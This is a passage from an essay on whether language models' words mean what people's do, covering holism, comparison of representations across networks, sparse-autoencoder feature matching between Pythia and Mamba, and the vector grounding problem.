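If every feature contributes to the meaning of "cat", a vet and someone with a cat allergy mean different things by the word. Its meaning also changes whenever a person learns something new about cats. Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this objection to holism in general and to the philosopher Paul Churchland in particular.

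Churchland identified concepts with positions in a network's space of activations, so two people's concepts of a cat could be similar without being identical. Fodor and Lepore replied that distance is defined only within a single space. To compare positions in two people's spaces, we need to know which axes correspond. If axes correspond because they represent the same property, such as furriness, Churchland's account of when words have the same meaning already assumes that axes can have the same meaning.

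Laakso and Cottrell compared networks without matching their axes, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and in a longer paper in 2000. They measured the distances between activations within each network, then compared the two sets of distances. This method could, for example, compare a network that has one unit with a network that has two.

| | cat | dog | car | cat–dog | cat–car | dog–car |
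|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Network 2 | (0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (6, 8) | 2 | 10 | 8 |

*Illustrative only: the last three columns give the distances between activations.*

The distances in the second network are exactly twice those in the first, so the relative similarities are the same in both. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks on the same classification task and found similar patterns of distances even when the networks had different numbers of hidden units and different input encodings.

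Grindrod and colleagues propose a related test for language models. The meaning of "cat" is similar in two models to the extent that the words closest to it are the same in both. If eight of the ten closest words match, the meanings are close but not identical. Sameness of meaning is then a matter of degree, which is probably enough for conversation and translation. It is less clear whether this is enough for a strict contradiction, in which one person denies exactly what another asserts.

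We can't tell what a network's activations represent by matching distances. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle could represent the months or the hours on a clock. This problem is easy to overlook when we compare two English language models, because both have a token for "cat" and we can match the points by their labels. Those labels come from English speakers, not from the shape of either space.

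### Features shared between models

How much current models agree depends on what is compared. SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their features, so differences between the dictionaries of two models may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Comparisons that don't need matching features, such as Hu and colleagues' predictions of how context moves word vectors, seem to show more agreement.

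In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues compared a small transformer, Pythia-70m, with a state-space model, Mamba-130m. A state-space model compresses everything it has read into a running state of fixed size, instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. If both models learned the same features, those features would probably come from the language rather than from the transformer's design.

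The researchers ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 12,288 SAE features in Mamba, they looked for the best match among 32,768 features in Pythia, using a measure called the Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens where both features are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features, all but three, were aligned with a feature in Pythia. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The best matches all scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers used these scores to choose 0.35 as the alignment threshold. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and score 0.35, they share only about 52 tokens. Even at the highest score, 0.41, they share only about 58.

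The study also has no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score about 0.33, while two that are each active on 1% would score about 0.005. The same score could therefore be close to chance or far above it, depending on how often the features are active. It is also odd that no pair scored higher than 0.41, because features for the same common word should match almost perfectly. Pythia's larger dictionary gave each Mamba feature more possible matches, and Mamba's smaller dictionary may have made some of its features combine unrelated things.

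The three exceptions mostly concerned formatting, such as slashes in web addresses and the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that the two designs may differ in how they handle formatting but not in how they represent meaning, though three features are too few to support this. They also cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues that correlated the strengths of features in Mamba and Pythia and found broad agreement. That method uses more information than whether a feature is on or off.

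### Are the features about cats?

Even if two models had identical features, those features might not be about cats. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this worry with an imaginary octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages that two castaways send each other, then cuts the cable and replies to one of them in place of the other. It may use the word "coconut" well, but it would not be able to pick out a coconut from a group of objects.

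Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this example assumes that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. People understand "postage stamp" through the concept's role, which is that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. They don't understand it by knowing all the things it could refer to, since a stamp could be made of clear glass, or of pheromones in a postal service run by intelligent ants.

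Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as we can infer gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shapes them. They accept that reference can matter, but as one optional part of a concept's role. Their account is closer to the structuralist theory than to the feature theory, though a network could use features to implement the roles.

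Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, and that relations within a network can't explain why one of them fits our world. This is the problem of the months and the hours on a larger scale. Experiments with colour words suggest a solution. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a language model needs only a few examples to match its colour words to actual colours. The model already contained the relations between the colours, but it needed the examples to connect them to anything outside it.

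### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term *vector grounding problem* for the question of how a model's vectors can be about the world. In a 2026 summary of their work, they answer that an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries this information.

The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. But some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured them for doing so. If one becomes active when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

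A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who write about cats have usually seen some. Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning can meet the second. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers about cats favours internal states that carry accurate information about them. Both researchers suggest more cautiously that predicting text might sometimes be enough. For example, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces.

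Human raters reward the answers they believe to be true. If they all thought that cats could see in total darkness, fine-tuning would favour that answer. This makes it hard to tell whether the model's states have the function of tracking cats or of tracking what people think about cats. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

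Giving the model cameras would not automatically settle what its internal states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. The model would link "cat" to sights and sounds, but these would still be patterns in recorded data, so the question would remain. There may be a stronger case that newer robot models represent the world, since their training favours internal states that help them act successfully in it.

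Alternatively, models may inherit reference from the people whose words they learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on a community's text may refer in much the same way. If so, the word "cat" in a model's output could refer to cats regardless of which features are active.

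### If cats turned out to be robots

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars. It seems natural to say that cats would have turned out to be robots, not that there had never been any cats. "Animal", "mammal" and "alive" would all be false of them. We could extend the story so that their fur is only a projected image and mice are robots too. Every property people list for cats could turn out to be false, and "cat" would still refer to the things people had been pointing at and calling cats.

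The same features would be active for "cat" in people and in language models as before the discovery, but many of them would be false of cats. This is possible only if something other than the features makes the word refer to cats. A history of use or the kind of connection Fodor had in mind could do this. Not all words work this way. For example, if every supposed bachelor turned out to be married, there would be no bachelors.

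So if meaning includes reference, features can't be the whole meaning of a word like "cat". They could still account for what people expect of cats and infer about them, which Piantadosi and Hill consider the most important part of meaning.

In the University of Bristol abstract, Hinton describes large language models as the best model we have of how people understand language. Putnam's story doesn't refute this claim, because people would have understood "cat" well enough before they learned about the robots. But showing that a model can refer to cats isn't enough to support the claim, since the model could inherit the word from people who use it and still process it very differently from them.

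Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's internal states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training favours whatever helps the model succeed at its task. They don't claim that models understand anything. Models' weaker knowledge of touch and movement is one sign that they differ from people. SAE features that nobody can interpret might be another, although they could also be products of the SAE.
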